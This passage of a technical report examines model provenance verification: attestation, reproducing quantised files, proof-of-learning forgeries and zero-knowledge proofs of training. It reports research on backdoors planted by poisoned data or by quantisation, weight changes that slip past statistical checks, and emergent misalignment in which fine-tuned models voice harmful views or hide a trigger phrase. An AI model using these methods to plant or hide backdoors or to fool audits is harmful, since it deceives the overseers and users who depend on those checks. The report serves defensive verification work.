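With a quote, Birch can check that Fir's machine loaded the approved training program, even if Fir's staff are dishonest. C2PA has a similar extension, which can supplement or replace trust in the signer.

Birch now has to trust Intel to have built the chip properly and kept its keys safe, and trust whoever decided which measurements count as approved. The threat model also leaves out physical attacks. Fir, the cloud company, owns the building where the machines stand, so it would be unusually well placed to try one if it were dishonest.

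MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, treats the platform, the loaded software and the software's behaviour while running as three separate layers. A quote showing that the approved program loaded therefore doesn't show what the program did next or rule out poisoned repair records.

### The BERT case study

Spoczynski and colleagues tested the prototype by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model by current standards. They ran the job on Kubeflow, a system that manages machine-learning work as a series of steps. The client ran beside the job and read Kubeflow's information about runs and files, so they didn't have to change the training pipeline much. It sent its manifests to an extended version of Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. In a second case, they used rerankers (models that sort search results by relevance) built on base models with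 about two billion weights.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra training time | under 8% in every test, mainly from writing manifests |
| Time to verify a model | grows in proportion to model size |
| Saving from caching and parallel checks | up to 50% of verification time |
| Storage | no figure |

An 8% overhead would add 48 minutes to a ten-hour job. Heron's overhead may differ, because it depends on how many manifests the client writes. A long run with a single manifest at the end might slow down much less, and a run that recorded every checkpoint might slow down more. Spoczynski and colleagues call these tests preliminary and give no running times. They discuss several ways to save storage but give no measured baseline, so nobody can say how much storage Alder would need.

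The more serious omission is GPU work. Large models train on GPUs, often across many machines, while TDX protects a virtual machine running on a CPU. Spoczynski and colleagues secure data passing between the CPU and GPU, but leave attestation of the GPU itself to newer technology and training across several machines to future work. The prototype therefore couldn't provide attestation for most of the calculations in a training run like Heron's. Progress since then has been slow. In OpenSSF's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* (2025), Melara described GPU-based integrity checks for language models as a proof of concept still in development, and MITRE's 2026 draft covers GPU attestation only in an informative section.

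No one tested the Atlas prototype against attacks, and its security analysis relies on reasoning about the design. For convenience, Spoczynski and colleagues also built the verification service into the client. This puts the service, which has to be trusted, inside the system of a company they don't trust. A real deployment would have to separate the service from the client.

### The tool that people can download

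Intel Labs has also released Atlas CLI, a command-line tool based on the framework. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller write in *New Atlas CLI Open Source Tool Manages Machine Learning Model Provenance* that the tool writes the manifest after a job such as fine-tuning has finished, and that the trusted hardware is optional. Version 0.3.0 adds support for OpenSSF Model Signing, but Intel Labs still warns against using the tool in production on that version's page, *Atlas CLI*.

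In Intel Labs' *atlas-cli 0.3.0*, the operator can use the `link-dataset` command to connect a dataset to a model. This is weaker than having a client watch the job, because Birch could train on one dataset and link another, and the signature would still be valid. A student project, BU EC528's *Distributed ML Model Provenance System in Cloud-Native Environments*, aims to automate the work by watching a shared folder and writing a manifest for every new model or dataset. That would prevent missing records more than false ones, because a model copied into the folder would look much like one the training job had just produced.

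### When a link is missing

C2PA's guidance describes fine-tuning as easy to represent, which is true of the format. Birch's column in the table has the same fields as Cedar's, and Dogwood could add a third column. Each change to a model after release can have its own signed record, but only if the party making the change runs the client.

Suppose Birch's record is missing. If Birch made one and somebody later withheld it, Cedar's record still contains `5c7e...`, so a verifier can tell that an earlier record existed and ask for it. If Birch never ran the client, Cedar's record lists `e85a...` as its input but links to no earlier record. The verifier then can't tell whether Birch fine-tuned Heron 1.0 or trained a model of its own, because the chain would look the same in both cases.

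A gap at the end of the chain is harder to notice. When Dogwood trains Cedar's model on its job records without running the client, the log still contains an unbroken chain from Alder to `71c0...`, just as it would if Dogwood had never trained anything. Someone with access to the weights on Dogwood's machine will find that they don't match, but won't be able to tell from the mismatch what Dogwood did or which model it started from.

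Spoczynski and colleagues claim that the log makes undeclared inputs and deliberate omissions detectable. This is plausible when the verifier knows which steps to expect. If Birch orders data preparation, training and evaluation from Fir, and finds records for only two of the three, it knows something is wrong. After a public release, nobody has a list of expected steps. Alder can't know how many strangers will fine-tune Heron, so it can't tell which records ought to exist.

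Other parties, such as a hub, could refuse models that arrive without a record. Dogwood could also set up the agent's machine to load only weights that have a record, and use trusted hardware to show that this rule was in force. If an employee skipped the client, the new weights wouldn't start. But Dogwood would have to adopt the rule voluntarily, and the rule would cover only the weights, not the agent's notes and skills.

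## Repeating a conversion to check it, tested on 198 quantised models

An Atlas record of Cedar's step is only as reliable as the client that wrote it. Dogwood can instead check Cedar's claim by re-derivation, which here means repeating the quantisation of Heron-Repair. If the resulting file matches Cedar's, Dogwood doesn't have to trust Cedar or a chip maker. Liu and Tsai investigated how often this would work for the most downloaded quantised models, using an Apple computer and a workstation.

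### What determines the quantised file

In most of the formats studied, the quantiser searches for the shared scale that loses the least precision across each block of weights. That scale affects every code in the block. For example, the weight of 0.047 that became code 5 at a scale of 0.01 becomes code 4 at a scale of 0.0105.

Many quantisers first run the model on sample text to measure which weights matter most, then preserve those weights more accurately. They save the measurements in a file called an importance matrix.

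Liu and Tsai write the whole conversion as a function:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

| Symbol | Meaning | In Cedar's step |
|---|---|---|
| Q | the quantised file | 4-bit Heron-Repair |
| W | the full-precision weights | Heron-Repair |
| θ | the recipe, which sets the format of each tensor (a named array of weights) | mostly 4-bit, some tensors at higher precision |
| C | the calibration data | Cedar's importance matrix |
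| M | the other files | tokenizer, chat template, metadata |
| E | the environment | converter release, compiler, processor type, arithmetic settings |

Birch's signature covers only W. Cedar can honestly produce different versions of Q from W by changing the recipe, calibration text or computer, so Dogwood can't use the signature on W to decide which Q to accept. Cedar's signature on Q doesn't prove that Q was made from W either, because Cedar could also sign a file made from another model.

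### 198 repositories and no complete record

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai selected the 200 GGUF repositories most downloaded from Hugging Face over the previous 30 days. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers.

They examined one file from each repository, downloading only its header, and asked whether an outsider could find all of the following:

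- the full-precision weights
- the quantiser and its version
- the importance matrix, if the publisher used one
- the environment

None of the 198 models passed. GGUF has no standard field for the quantiser's version or the environment, so no file could have passed on its header alone. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the arithmetic setting discussed below.

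The result of 0 out of 198 means that nobody could verify these files from their records, not that nobody could reproduce them. For 148 of the repositories, the weights and calibration data were available, and only the version and environment were missing. That count is generous because a fine-tuned model could qualify on the weights of its parent model. The count fell to 111 if the repository itself had to contain full-precision weights.

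A checker can also guess the environment, and a match confirms the guess. Liu and Tsai showed this works for at least three of the 198 files. They didn't try it on the rest, so the number could be much higher.

### Reproducing eight files

A trial used four repositories from bartowski, a publisher who discloses more than most. Each contained a full-precision model, its importance matrix, and 4-bit and 8-bit versions, and each model card named the llama.cpp release. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and three sizes of Qwen3.5.

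Using only what the cards disclosed, Liu and Tsai reproduced one of the eight files, the 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B. They then supplied two settings that the cards left out. One was the recipe. The cards for the Qwen3.5 models gave the format as "Q4_K_M", a standard preset, but the publisher had departed from it for 75 to 100 tensors. The other was floating-point contraction, a compiler setting that affects rounding.

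The table shows how many of the 335 tensors in the smallest model's 4-bit file matched. Arm64 is the processor type in recent Apple computers, and x86 is the type in most PCs.

| Information used | arm64, default build | arm64, contraction off | x86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card only | 140 | 260 | 260 |
| Card and recipe | 193 | 335 | 335 |

With both settings, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 and five on arm64. Two of the arm64 failures were trivial because one tensor in each file contained blocks of zeros, which the two processor types store as different bytes with the same numerical value.

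The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B failed on both. It was made with an older llama.cpp release, which adapts the program to the processor of the machine that compiles it, and Liu and Tsai never found the combination the publisher used. Their best attempt matched 170 of 339 tensors. The publisher may well have made the file as claimed, but Liu and Tsai could not confirm this.

Although the settings were missing, a checker can recover the recipe from the header of each quantised file, which lists the format of every tensor. Liu and Tsai did this for a Granite model that bartowski had quantised, and the number of matching tensors rose from 263 to all 363. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated process that IBM uses to convert its own Granite models. Someone who downloads those files relies on one company for both W and Q, though IBM's name alone doesn't prove which W the process used.

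All eight files came from one unusually open publisher, so the trial shows that re-derivation can work, but not how often it would. The trial also compared only the weights. The llama.cpp quantiser writes the importance matrix's location on the publisher's computer into the file, so two files with identical weights can have different whole-file digests. Cedar's attestation gives only a whole-file digest, `71c0...`, so Dogwood could fail to match it even after reproducing the weights exactly.

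The importance matrix caused more trouble. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute it for the smallest model from the same text the publisher had used, with the same digest. None of the matrix's 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, yet quantising with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors. Cedar would therefore have to publish the matrix itself, not just a link to the sample text.

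### How rounding changes the bytes

Computers round most results of floating-point arithmetic, the usual way of calculating with fractions. To compute *a* × *b* + *c*, a processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Many processors can also do both in one fused operation, which rounds only at the end. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.11 − 1.36:

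- Separate steps: 1.3653 rounds to 1.37, and 1.37 − 1.36 = 0.01.
- Fused: 1.3653 − 1.36 = 0.0053.

Real computers keep more digits, so the differences are usually far smaller. But when two scales are almost equally good, a tiny difference can change which one the quantiser picks, and that can change the codes. In floating-point contraction, the compiler replaces separate steps with fused ones. The arm64 build did this by default, but the x86 build didn't.

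Liu and Tsai quantised the same 1.5-billion-weight model into four formats on both machines. Repeating a conversion ten times on one machine always gave identical files. Three of the four formats gave different files on the two machines. The exception was an 8-bit format that doesn't search for a scale.

Turning contraction off with one compiler setting, `-ffp-contract=off`, made the files in all four formats identical across the two machines. Liu and Tsai checked whether this made the model worse, but for only one model and one format. They used perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. It rose from 10.744 to 10.750, an increase of 0.06%, too small to distinguish from chance. A developer proposed in July 2026 that llama.cpp adopt the setting, but its maintainers hadn't done so by September.

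### Why a near match is weaker evidence

Dogwood could instead accept Cedar's file if it differed only slightly from Dogwood's own conversion. In one comparison, rounding differences between honest conversions changed 0.22% of the weights, most of them very slightly. Changing a code by one step typically moved its weight about 20 times as far. A checker can therefore count the larger changes and reject a file that has too many.

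The difficulty is deciding how many differences are too many. A checker who doesn't know Cedar's environment has to allow for the largest difference that an honest conversion would produce in any plausible environment. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, that allowance could hide about two million random one-step changes.

An attacker also doesn't have to place changes at random. Liu and Tsai made small alterations that stayed within all their statistical limits but changed the model's answer to two of the three prompts they tried. An exact comparison would have caught these alterations, so Liu and Tsai recommend making the conversion exactly repeatable. They treat their statistics only as a measure of what can go undetected when it isn't.

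### Checking a random sample

A checker could also save work by repeating only part of the conversion. Suppose Cedar's file has *N* units and someone has altered *m* of them. If Dogwood picks *k* units at random and repeats the conversion for each, its chance of finding at least one altered unit is

P = 1 − (1 − m/N)^k

The term in brackets is the chance that one pick misses, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that every pick misses. With 1% of the units altered and 300 picks:

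P = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million units of 256 weights each. Checking only three hundred of them saves a lot of work, but it works only if the attacker has altered a large part of the file.

| Altered units | Share of the file | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| 2,700 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.0004% | about 810,000 |
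| 1 | 0.000004% | about 25.7 million |

The formula allows for picking the same unit twice, which makes little difference in the first three rows. The last row assumes that Dogwood checks each unit at most once, in which case it would have to check 95% of the file.

Spot checks are least useful against careful attackers, who alter as little as possible. Spot checks may not save much downloading either. Dogwood needs to confirm that each unit's source weights are genuine, and with an ordinary digest of W it can do that only after downloading all of W, about 14 GB for a model of this size. Liu and Tsai prefer repeating the whole conversion where possible. The same arithmetic applies to a checker who repeats random segments of a training run, where a full repeat takes far more computation.

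### Debian's experience with rebuilding software

Debian, a free operating system, distributes ready-built programs, and volunteers rebuild them from source to see whether the bytes match. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, environment and instructions can recreate identical files. When Debian builds a package, it saves a description of the environment in a `.buildinfo` file, but GGUF has no equivalent.

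Volunteers test Debian in two ways. One test uses the `.buildinfo` file to recreate the original environment and compares the result with the package that Debian distributes. It runs on rebuilderd, a server program from the Reproducible Builds (2026) project. In May 2026, it reproduced 97.2% of packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in forky, Debian's next release. The other test deliberately varies the environment. Reproducible Builds gives its success rate as 95.4% for the same release and processor type.

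Turning off contraction makes a GGUF conversion more likely to pass the stress test. Recording the compiler and processor type would allow the first kind of test. That test is enough for Dogwood, which wants to check one particular file. Gevers, of Debian's release team, considers it the test that matters to users, because it covers the programs they run.

Levsen's list of common causes of mismatches starts with timestamps and the names of folders on the build machine. A build can leave these out or set them to fixed values without affecting the program. Rounding differences in quantisation are part of the weights, so a quantiser can't remove them without changing the model.

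Debian's high rates also took more than a decade of work, and contributors fixed over 4,300 reproducibility bugs. In May 2026 the project began to enforce reproducibility. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that Debian's next release would exclude new packages that nobody could reproduce and updates that made a reproducible package unreproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions. A model hub could adopt a similar rule, but it would first have to persuade publishers to keep the records.

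Most users won't rebuild anything, so they rely on whoever does. Levsen asks other people to run rebuilding services because he doesn't want users to trust only him. Liu and Tsai propose that independent rebuilders of models publish signed results in a transparency log. Dogwood could then look up Cedar's file without converting Heron-Repair itself. If an honest conversion can produce only one result, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a doctored file.

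### What the IETF draft leaves out

A proposal for signed records already includes quantisation. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, describes a chain of signed records that starts with the training data and continues through the weights, quantisation and deployment to each answer the model gives. It is an individual's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard. In the version of March 2026, the quantisation record has these main fields:

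- the digests of the full-precision weights and the quantised file
- the method, such as Q4_K_M
- the name and digest of the quantisation program
- for each layer, both digests and the size of the errors that quantisation introduced

It has no field for the importance matrix or the build environment. The program's digest would help a checker who has the same program and a suitable machine, but it doesn't tell anyone else how to build an equivalent program. Liu and Tsai, who cite the revised draft of August 2026, report that it still doesn't require the calibration data.

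The draft advises checkers to reject a file if its errors exceed a set limit. This is another test for a near match, and a file with a few well-chosen changes could pass it. The March version's procedure for checking the full chain has no step for the quantisation record. That version's record for weights also has no field for a base model, so Birch could use that record to name its repair records but not Heron 1.0.

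The draft's threats include a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantised. Sharif cites research in which this attack succeeded 88.7% of the time. Liu and Tsai ran published attack code on a small model and got no working backdoor, though they call the run preliminary. If Birch had prepared Heron-Repair this way, Cedar's conversion would still be honest and Dogwood's repeat would match it exactly. The errors in each layer could also look normal. Re-derivation shows that Cedar performed the conversion it described, but Dogwood still has to decide whether to trust Birch's weights.

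### Which changes to Heron someone could repeat

To make its step repeatable, Cedar could replace its short attestation with a fuller one. The digests are invented:

```
subject:      heron-repair-q4             sha256: 71c0...
              weights only                sha256: 4d1e...
input:        heron-repair                sha256: e85a...
recipe:       format of every tensor      sha256: 90fa...
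calibration:  importance matrix           sha256: c3b7...
other files:  tokenizer, chat template    sha256: 17d8...
environment:  converter 3.2, compiler version, x86,
              contraction off
signed by:    Cedar
```

Cedar would publish the importance matrix with it. Re-derivation works only if the checker can obtain the inputs and the step gives the same result each time. The other changes to Heron don't meet both conditions.

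| Change | Can a checker get the inputs? | Would a repeat give the same result? |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar quantises the model | yes, with the fuller record | yes, on the tested kinds of machine |
| Birch fine-tunes it | only if Birch shares its repair records | perhaps not |
| The agent writes notes and skills | no | no |
| Dogwood updates the weights | not unless it saved the job records | perhaps not |

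Birch can record its inputs, but its customers' repair records are private. Dogwood could hire an auditor to repeat Birch's work under a confidentiality agreement. However, training on GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the auditor might get slightly different weights and be unable to tell whether Birch had cheated.

The agent's notes and skills meet neither condition. Before it wrote the skill for ordering from a second supplier, the agent read a customer's message, a stock page and its own earlier notes. Dogwood kept no complete copy of these, and the stock page has since changed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the agent might write a different skill even from the same material.

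Dogwood's weight update has the same gaps, because it trains on job records that the agent produced. If Dogwood had saved every job record and training setting, an auditor could try the training again without repeating the jobs. Dogwood didn't save them all, so the auditor would lack the necessary inputs. Even with those inputs, repeating the training might not produce the same weights.

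## Proofs that a training step took place

An auditor who repeats Birch's fine-tuning can allow for small differences in the weights by checking the training in short pieces, or can try to remove the differences. Birch could also produce a mathematical proof that it trained as it claims, and the auditor could check the proof without seeing the repair records. Such proofs take much more computation to produce.

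### Checkpoints and a tolerance

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking short pieces of a training run, both to settle disputes over who trained a model and to let companies verify training they pay others to do.

During training, Birch keeps a log of the weights every *k* steps, the examples used in each step, the digests of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. It encrypts the log for the auditor, signs it and publishes it. The auditor then works through it:

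1. The starting weights must either look random in a statistical test or have a log of their own. Heron-Repair starts from Heron 1.0, so the auditor also needs Alder's log.
2. In each epoch (one pass through the data), the auditor picks the *Q* segments in which the weights changed most. Honest changes tend to be small, so Jia and colleagues expect a forger's shortcuts to show up as large ones.
3. The auditor loads the weights from the start of each chosen segment and repeats its *k* steps.
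4. The segment passes if the distance between the recomputed weights and the stored ones is at most δ.

Suppose a model has two weights. The log records them as (0.412, −0.087), and the auditor gets (0.413, −0.085). The distance between the two pairs is √(0.001² + 0.002²) ≈ 0.0022, so the segment passes if δ is 0.005.

For the costs, suppose Birch trains for three epochs of 1,000 steps, Heron's weights take up 10 GB, *k* is 100 and *Q* is 2:

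- Storage: 3 × 1,000 / 100 × 10 GB = 300 GB
- Steps the auditor repeats: 3 × 2 × 100 = 600 of 3,000, or 20%
- Expected share of the repair records the auditor needs: 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ ≈ 49%

Saving the weights every 500 steps would cut the storage to 60 GB, but an auditor who still checked two segments per epoch would repeat the whole run. The third figure is awkward for Birch because its customers' records are private. Birch can withhold the records until someone asks for a check, since the digests in the log stop it from substituting different ones later, but it must show them then.

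### Why δ can't be zero

Jia and colleagues measured how much a model's weights differ when a training run is repeated faithfully. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and repeated the run with the same starting weights, data order and settings. Repeating a single step gave almost identical weights. After all 200 epochs, the two sets of weights were about 96% as far apart as those of two models trained independently. Settings that make the software less random reduced this to 57%, but they slowed the training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. These settings didn't help with a larger classifier.

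The auditor would therefore learn almost nothing from comparing only the final weights. Over a short segment, the drift stays small enough for δ to lie between it and the distance between unrelated models. One checkpoint per epoch was enough in these tests, and many developers already save checkpoints that often.

### How researchers forged the logs

Jia and colleagues assumed that a forger has the final weights and can see and alter the training data, but doesn't know the original trainer's random choices. They argued that reconstructing the training backwards from the final weights would take at least as much work as training.

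*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes a way to forge a proof with less computation. The forger makes up intermediate checkpoints, then slightly alters training examples until a training step on them leads from one checkpoint to roughly the next. The attack assumes that the forger can choose the data, which the original threat model allows, and that the auditor accepts any discrepancy within δ.

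*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), from the same laboratory as the original scheme, presented forgeries that need less computation and exploit the auditor's checking rules. In the example above, Birch's log has ten segments per epoch and the auditor checks the two with the largest changes. A forger who knows this can train honestly in two segments, make their changes the largest, and invent the other eight. The paper concluded that nobody can prove this kind of check secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

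The original definition of security is also too narrow for provenance. Jia and colleagues count a forgery as a success only if it takes less work than the training did. If Birch had trained on records it had no right to use, it might be willing to do just as much work to produce a false log listing other data.

### Checking the data and settling disputes exactly

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud define proof-of-training-data as any procedure by which a trainer can convince someone else which data produced a model. One of their methods makes the trainer commit in advance to the random seed that determines choices such as the data order, so the trainer can't search for a seed that suits a forgery.

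Another check relies on a model's tendency to temporarily overfit to examples it has just seen. If Birch's log lists certain repair records just before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should predict them unusually well. Records that Birch listed but never used wouldn't show this effect. Choi and colleagues report that their checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature.

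The overfitting test is better at finding listed examples that Birch didn't use than at finding unlisted examples that it did use. An auditor can't test for an unlisted document without knowing to look for it, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed the need for δ. Their method trains at higher precision than necessary and rounds the intermediate results, which erases most hardware differences. But rounding can enlarge a difference between results close to a rounding boundary. For example, if one GPU gets 0.4999 and another gets 0.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 0 and 1. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such results, and the auditor copies those decisions. The researchers got identical weights on three types of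 NVIDIA GPU for an image classifier and for GPT-2 (117 million weights).

Exact results also make disputes easy to settle. If Birch and the auditor each store a digest of the weights after every step, they can find the first mismatch by comparing the digests halfway through the run, then halfway through the half that contains it, and so on. For 3,000 steps, this takes at most 12 comparisons. A referee then repeats only that step to see who is right. But the auditor still needs Birch's data and enough computing power to repeat the run.

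### What a zero-knowledge proof of training establishes

Balan and colleagues list three defining properties of a zero-knowledge proof: an honest prover can convince an honest checker of a true statement, nobody can convince the checker of a false one, and the exchange reveals only that the statement is true. In practice, most systems guarantee the second property only against attackers with limited computing power.

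These proofs rely on commitments, which, like the digests in an Atlas record, tie Birch to its repair records without revealing them.

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) define the goal in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* as having the trainer commit to a dataset and a model, then prove that correct training on the dataset produced the model, without revealing anything more about either. This avoids both weaknesses of proof-of-learning, because the auditor doesn't see the data and a forger would have to break the cryptography.

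Proving that a training step took place requires a lot of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is substantially harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because it runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness. The prover has to turn all the arithmetic of each step into equations, including the calculation of how to adjust every weight.

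*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), by Garg and colleagues, presented the first practical protocol, which handled logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 262,144 records. Kaizen, a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, handles neural networks. After each training step, its prover makes a proof that the step was correct and that the previous proof was valid. The final proof therefore stays the same size however long the training lasts, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains.

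In ZKAudit, another system, the trainer first commits to the data and weights and proves that the training took place. Auditors can later request the results of calculations on the data and weights, each with a proof that the result is correct.

### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

Birch would fine-tune an existing model, the case that Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) consider in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. They reduce the work by training only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a larger matrix of frozen weights. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 adapter for it has only 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536. The prover has to show how those 65,536 numbers changed and that the frozen weights stayed the same.

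For Heron-Repair, the procedure would be:

1. **Commit.** Before training, Birch publishes the digest of Heron 1.0, a Merkle root for the repair records, and the digest of a manifest. Each leaf of the tree covers one example, its source, its licence and the code that prepared it. The manifest fixes the training settings and any limits on the data, such as a maximum share of medical examples.
2. **Choose examples.** Birch can draw them with a public seed, so that anyone can recompute the choice. It can also keep the choice secret and prove only that every example belongs to the committed dataset.
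3. **Prove each step.** Birch proves that it used permitted examples, calculated the adjustment as declared and changed only the adapter. The proof includes the digests from before and after the step, which links it to its neighbours.
4. **Combine.** Birch folds the proofs for all the steps into one.
5. **Check.** The auditor checks that proof against the values Birch published in step 1.

The proof hides the examples, the adjustments and, if Birch wishes, which examples went into which step. The auditor learns the digests, the settings and whether Birch kept to the data limits. The published weights are a separate privacy risk, because a model can memorise training examples and reproduce them in its output.

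Proving a step took 16.8 seconds for a rank-8 adapter with sequences of 2,048 tokens, on a server with several 80 GB GPUs. A rank-16 adapter took 31.2 seconds, and a rank-8 adapter with sequences twice as long took 40 seconds. Keeping the choice of examples secret added about 6%. At 16.8 seconds each, Birch's 3,000 steps would take 14 hours to prove one after another. When Akgül and colleagues deliberately altered the learning rate or another setting during training, the proofs failed, as they should.

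The system uses fixed-point numbers and looks up approximate values for some functions, because proving exact floating-point arithmetic takes a lot of computation. These approximations raised perplexity by 2.2% for rank 8, and they require an error allowance at each step. Forgers broke proof-of-learning partly by exploiting its error tolerance, so this allowance needs thorough testing. Akgül and colleagues state that attacks on it don't succeed, but give no figures.

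The paper's other results also need independent confirmation. It never names the base model or gives its size, so nobody can judge what 16.8 seconds per step means for Heron. Its main dataset has 200,000 examples, or 3,125 steps per epoch at 64 examples per step, yet the paper reports figures for an epoch proof that covers 10,000 steps. Some of its references also credit the wrong people. The paper clearly describes what a fine-tuning proof should cover, but its timings are weak evidence that such a proof would be practical for Birch today.

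Shi and Tao (2025) also prove LoRA fine-tuning in *zkLoRA*, and they tested their system on LLaMA models with up to 13 billion weights. Suzuki (2026) notes in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* that Shi and Tao's paper is now titled *VeriLoRA*, and that a different group has published an unrelated system called ZKLoRA.

### Speed and scale

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare their own system with four earlier ones. The table adds Verifiable Fine-Tuning to their figures.

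| System | Model | Weights | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues' protocol | logistic regression | about 1,000 | 10 minutes, after about an hour of preparation | 350 MB | 30 seconds |
| DPproof | logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours | none, because the auditor takes part throughout | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per step | 9 kB | 6 ms |
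| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step | 1.63 MB | 130 ms |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, rank 8 | unnamed language model | not stated | 16.8 seconds per step | 4.1 MB | 181 ms |
| zkLLMPoT | four language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds per test | 17 to 20 MiB | under 0.5 seconds |

DPproof is slow partly because it also proves that the training limited how much the model can reveal about any one record. Kaizen would take about 31 days to prove 3,000 training steps for a model with less than 1% as many weights as the smallest language model in the table.

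The number of weights is only a rough guide to how long a training step takes to prove. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for a network with 10 million weights, about as many as in Kaizen's test. Networks of the same size can need very different amounts of arithmetic per step, and the two systems build their proofs differently.

zkLLMPoT, in the last row of the table, is the largest and most recent result. It proves a finished model's score on a test, not that any training took place. The auditor first chooses a measure and an acceptable range, and the trainer commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses the test text, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit it. The trainer runs the model on the text and proves the score. The proof takes the same amount of computation whether training took ten steps or ten million.

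Liang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn against treating a certificate as a guarantee of a model's provenance. If Birch had trained Heron-Repair on stolen records, Birch could still prove that the model earned an excellent score.

The timings are also estimates. Liang and colleagues timed each type of operation separately, on made-up numbers with the right dimensions, and added up the results. For a model with 13 billion weights, the total was 131 seconds. Each figure covers one sequence of 512 tokens, so a test with a thousand prompts could take many hours. Committing to the weights takes additional time, a little over two minutes per billion weights, but the trainer does this only once per model.

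### Linking training to the rest of the pipeline

Balan and colleagues want a chain of proofs from the raw data to each answer the model gives. They divide the work into checking the raw data, preparing it, training the model, evaluating it, using it, and removing data on request. Each proof must use the previous proof's output commitment as its input commitment. In 2025 they knew of no complete implementation. They also found no general standard for distributing zero-knowledge proofs, so proofs from different companies might be incompatible.

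Verifiable Fine-Tuning covers only part of this chain. The manifest contains the digest of the code that prepared the data, but nobody proves that Birch ran that code on the original repair records. Birch could remove every complaint about a certain pump before committing to the dataset, and the training proof would still be valid.

The proof covers an adapter, but not the later steps in which Birch merges it into Heron's weights and Cedar quantises the result. If the inputs to those steps are public, a checker can repeat them, so neither needs a zero-knowledge proof. A practical chain would probably combine Alder's signature, a proof of Birch's private training and a repeat of Cedar's quantisation. Trusted hardware of the kind Atlas uses could replace Birch's proof, and would need less computation but give weaker assurance.

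Dogwood could use the same method for its weight updates, committing to the agent's job records and proving that it trained only on those, without showing anyone its customers' messages. Like an Atlas record, the proof would cover only the weights, and it wouldn't show that those weights are the ones running on Dogwood's computer. Suzuki built an agent whose weights are checked against a commitment every time its state advances, but it has only 416 weights, which never change.

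### A proven step can have an unforeseen effect

If all these gaps were closed and Birch could prove every step from the original repair records to the model in use, Dogwood would know exactly what Birch had done to Heron, but it still might not know how Heron would behave.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. In about 20% of its answers, it expressed harmful views, such as that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers.

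In a control experiment, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Training on this data did not produce the broad change in behaviour. This makes it hard to judge a training step from its record. Both datasets could have the same source, licence, subject and training settings, so a manifest like Birch's might describe them identically. Even a reader who examined the code would find the same flaws in both.

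The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. It gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and almost never without it. A buyer who tested that model without knowing the phrase would probably have approved it.

Later experiments showed that the change to the weights can be very small. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow datasets such as bad medical advice and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They found the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion weights. In a larger model, a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it. Verifiable Fine-Tuning takes the least computation for small adapters, so a step like this would be among the easiest to prove.

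A short training run can also reverse the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. A complete record would need to include even very short training runs, since one could introduce or remove the problem.

These experiments show that Dogwood can't rule out such an effect by reading the list of training data. None of them used an agent's own job records, so they leave open whether Dogwood's update would have it. To check, Dogwood would have to test the new weights on questions well outside appliance repair. An auditor could follow zkLLMPoT's order of events and choose the questions only after Dogwood had committed to the weights. Dogwood then couldn't prepare the model for them, though a hidden trigger could still escape the test.

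## Recognising a model's ancestry without records

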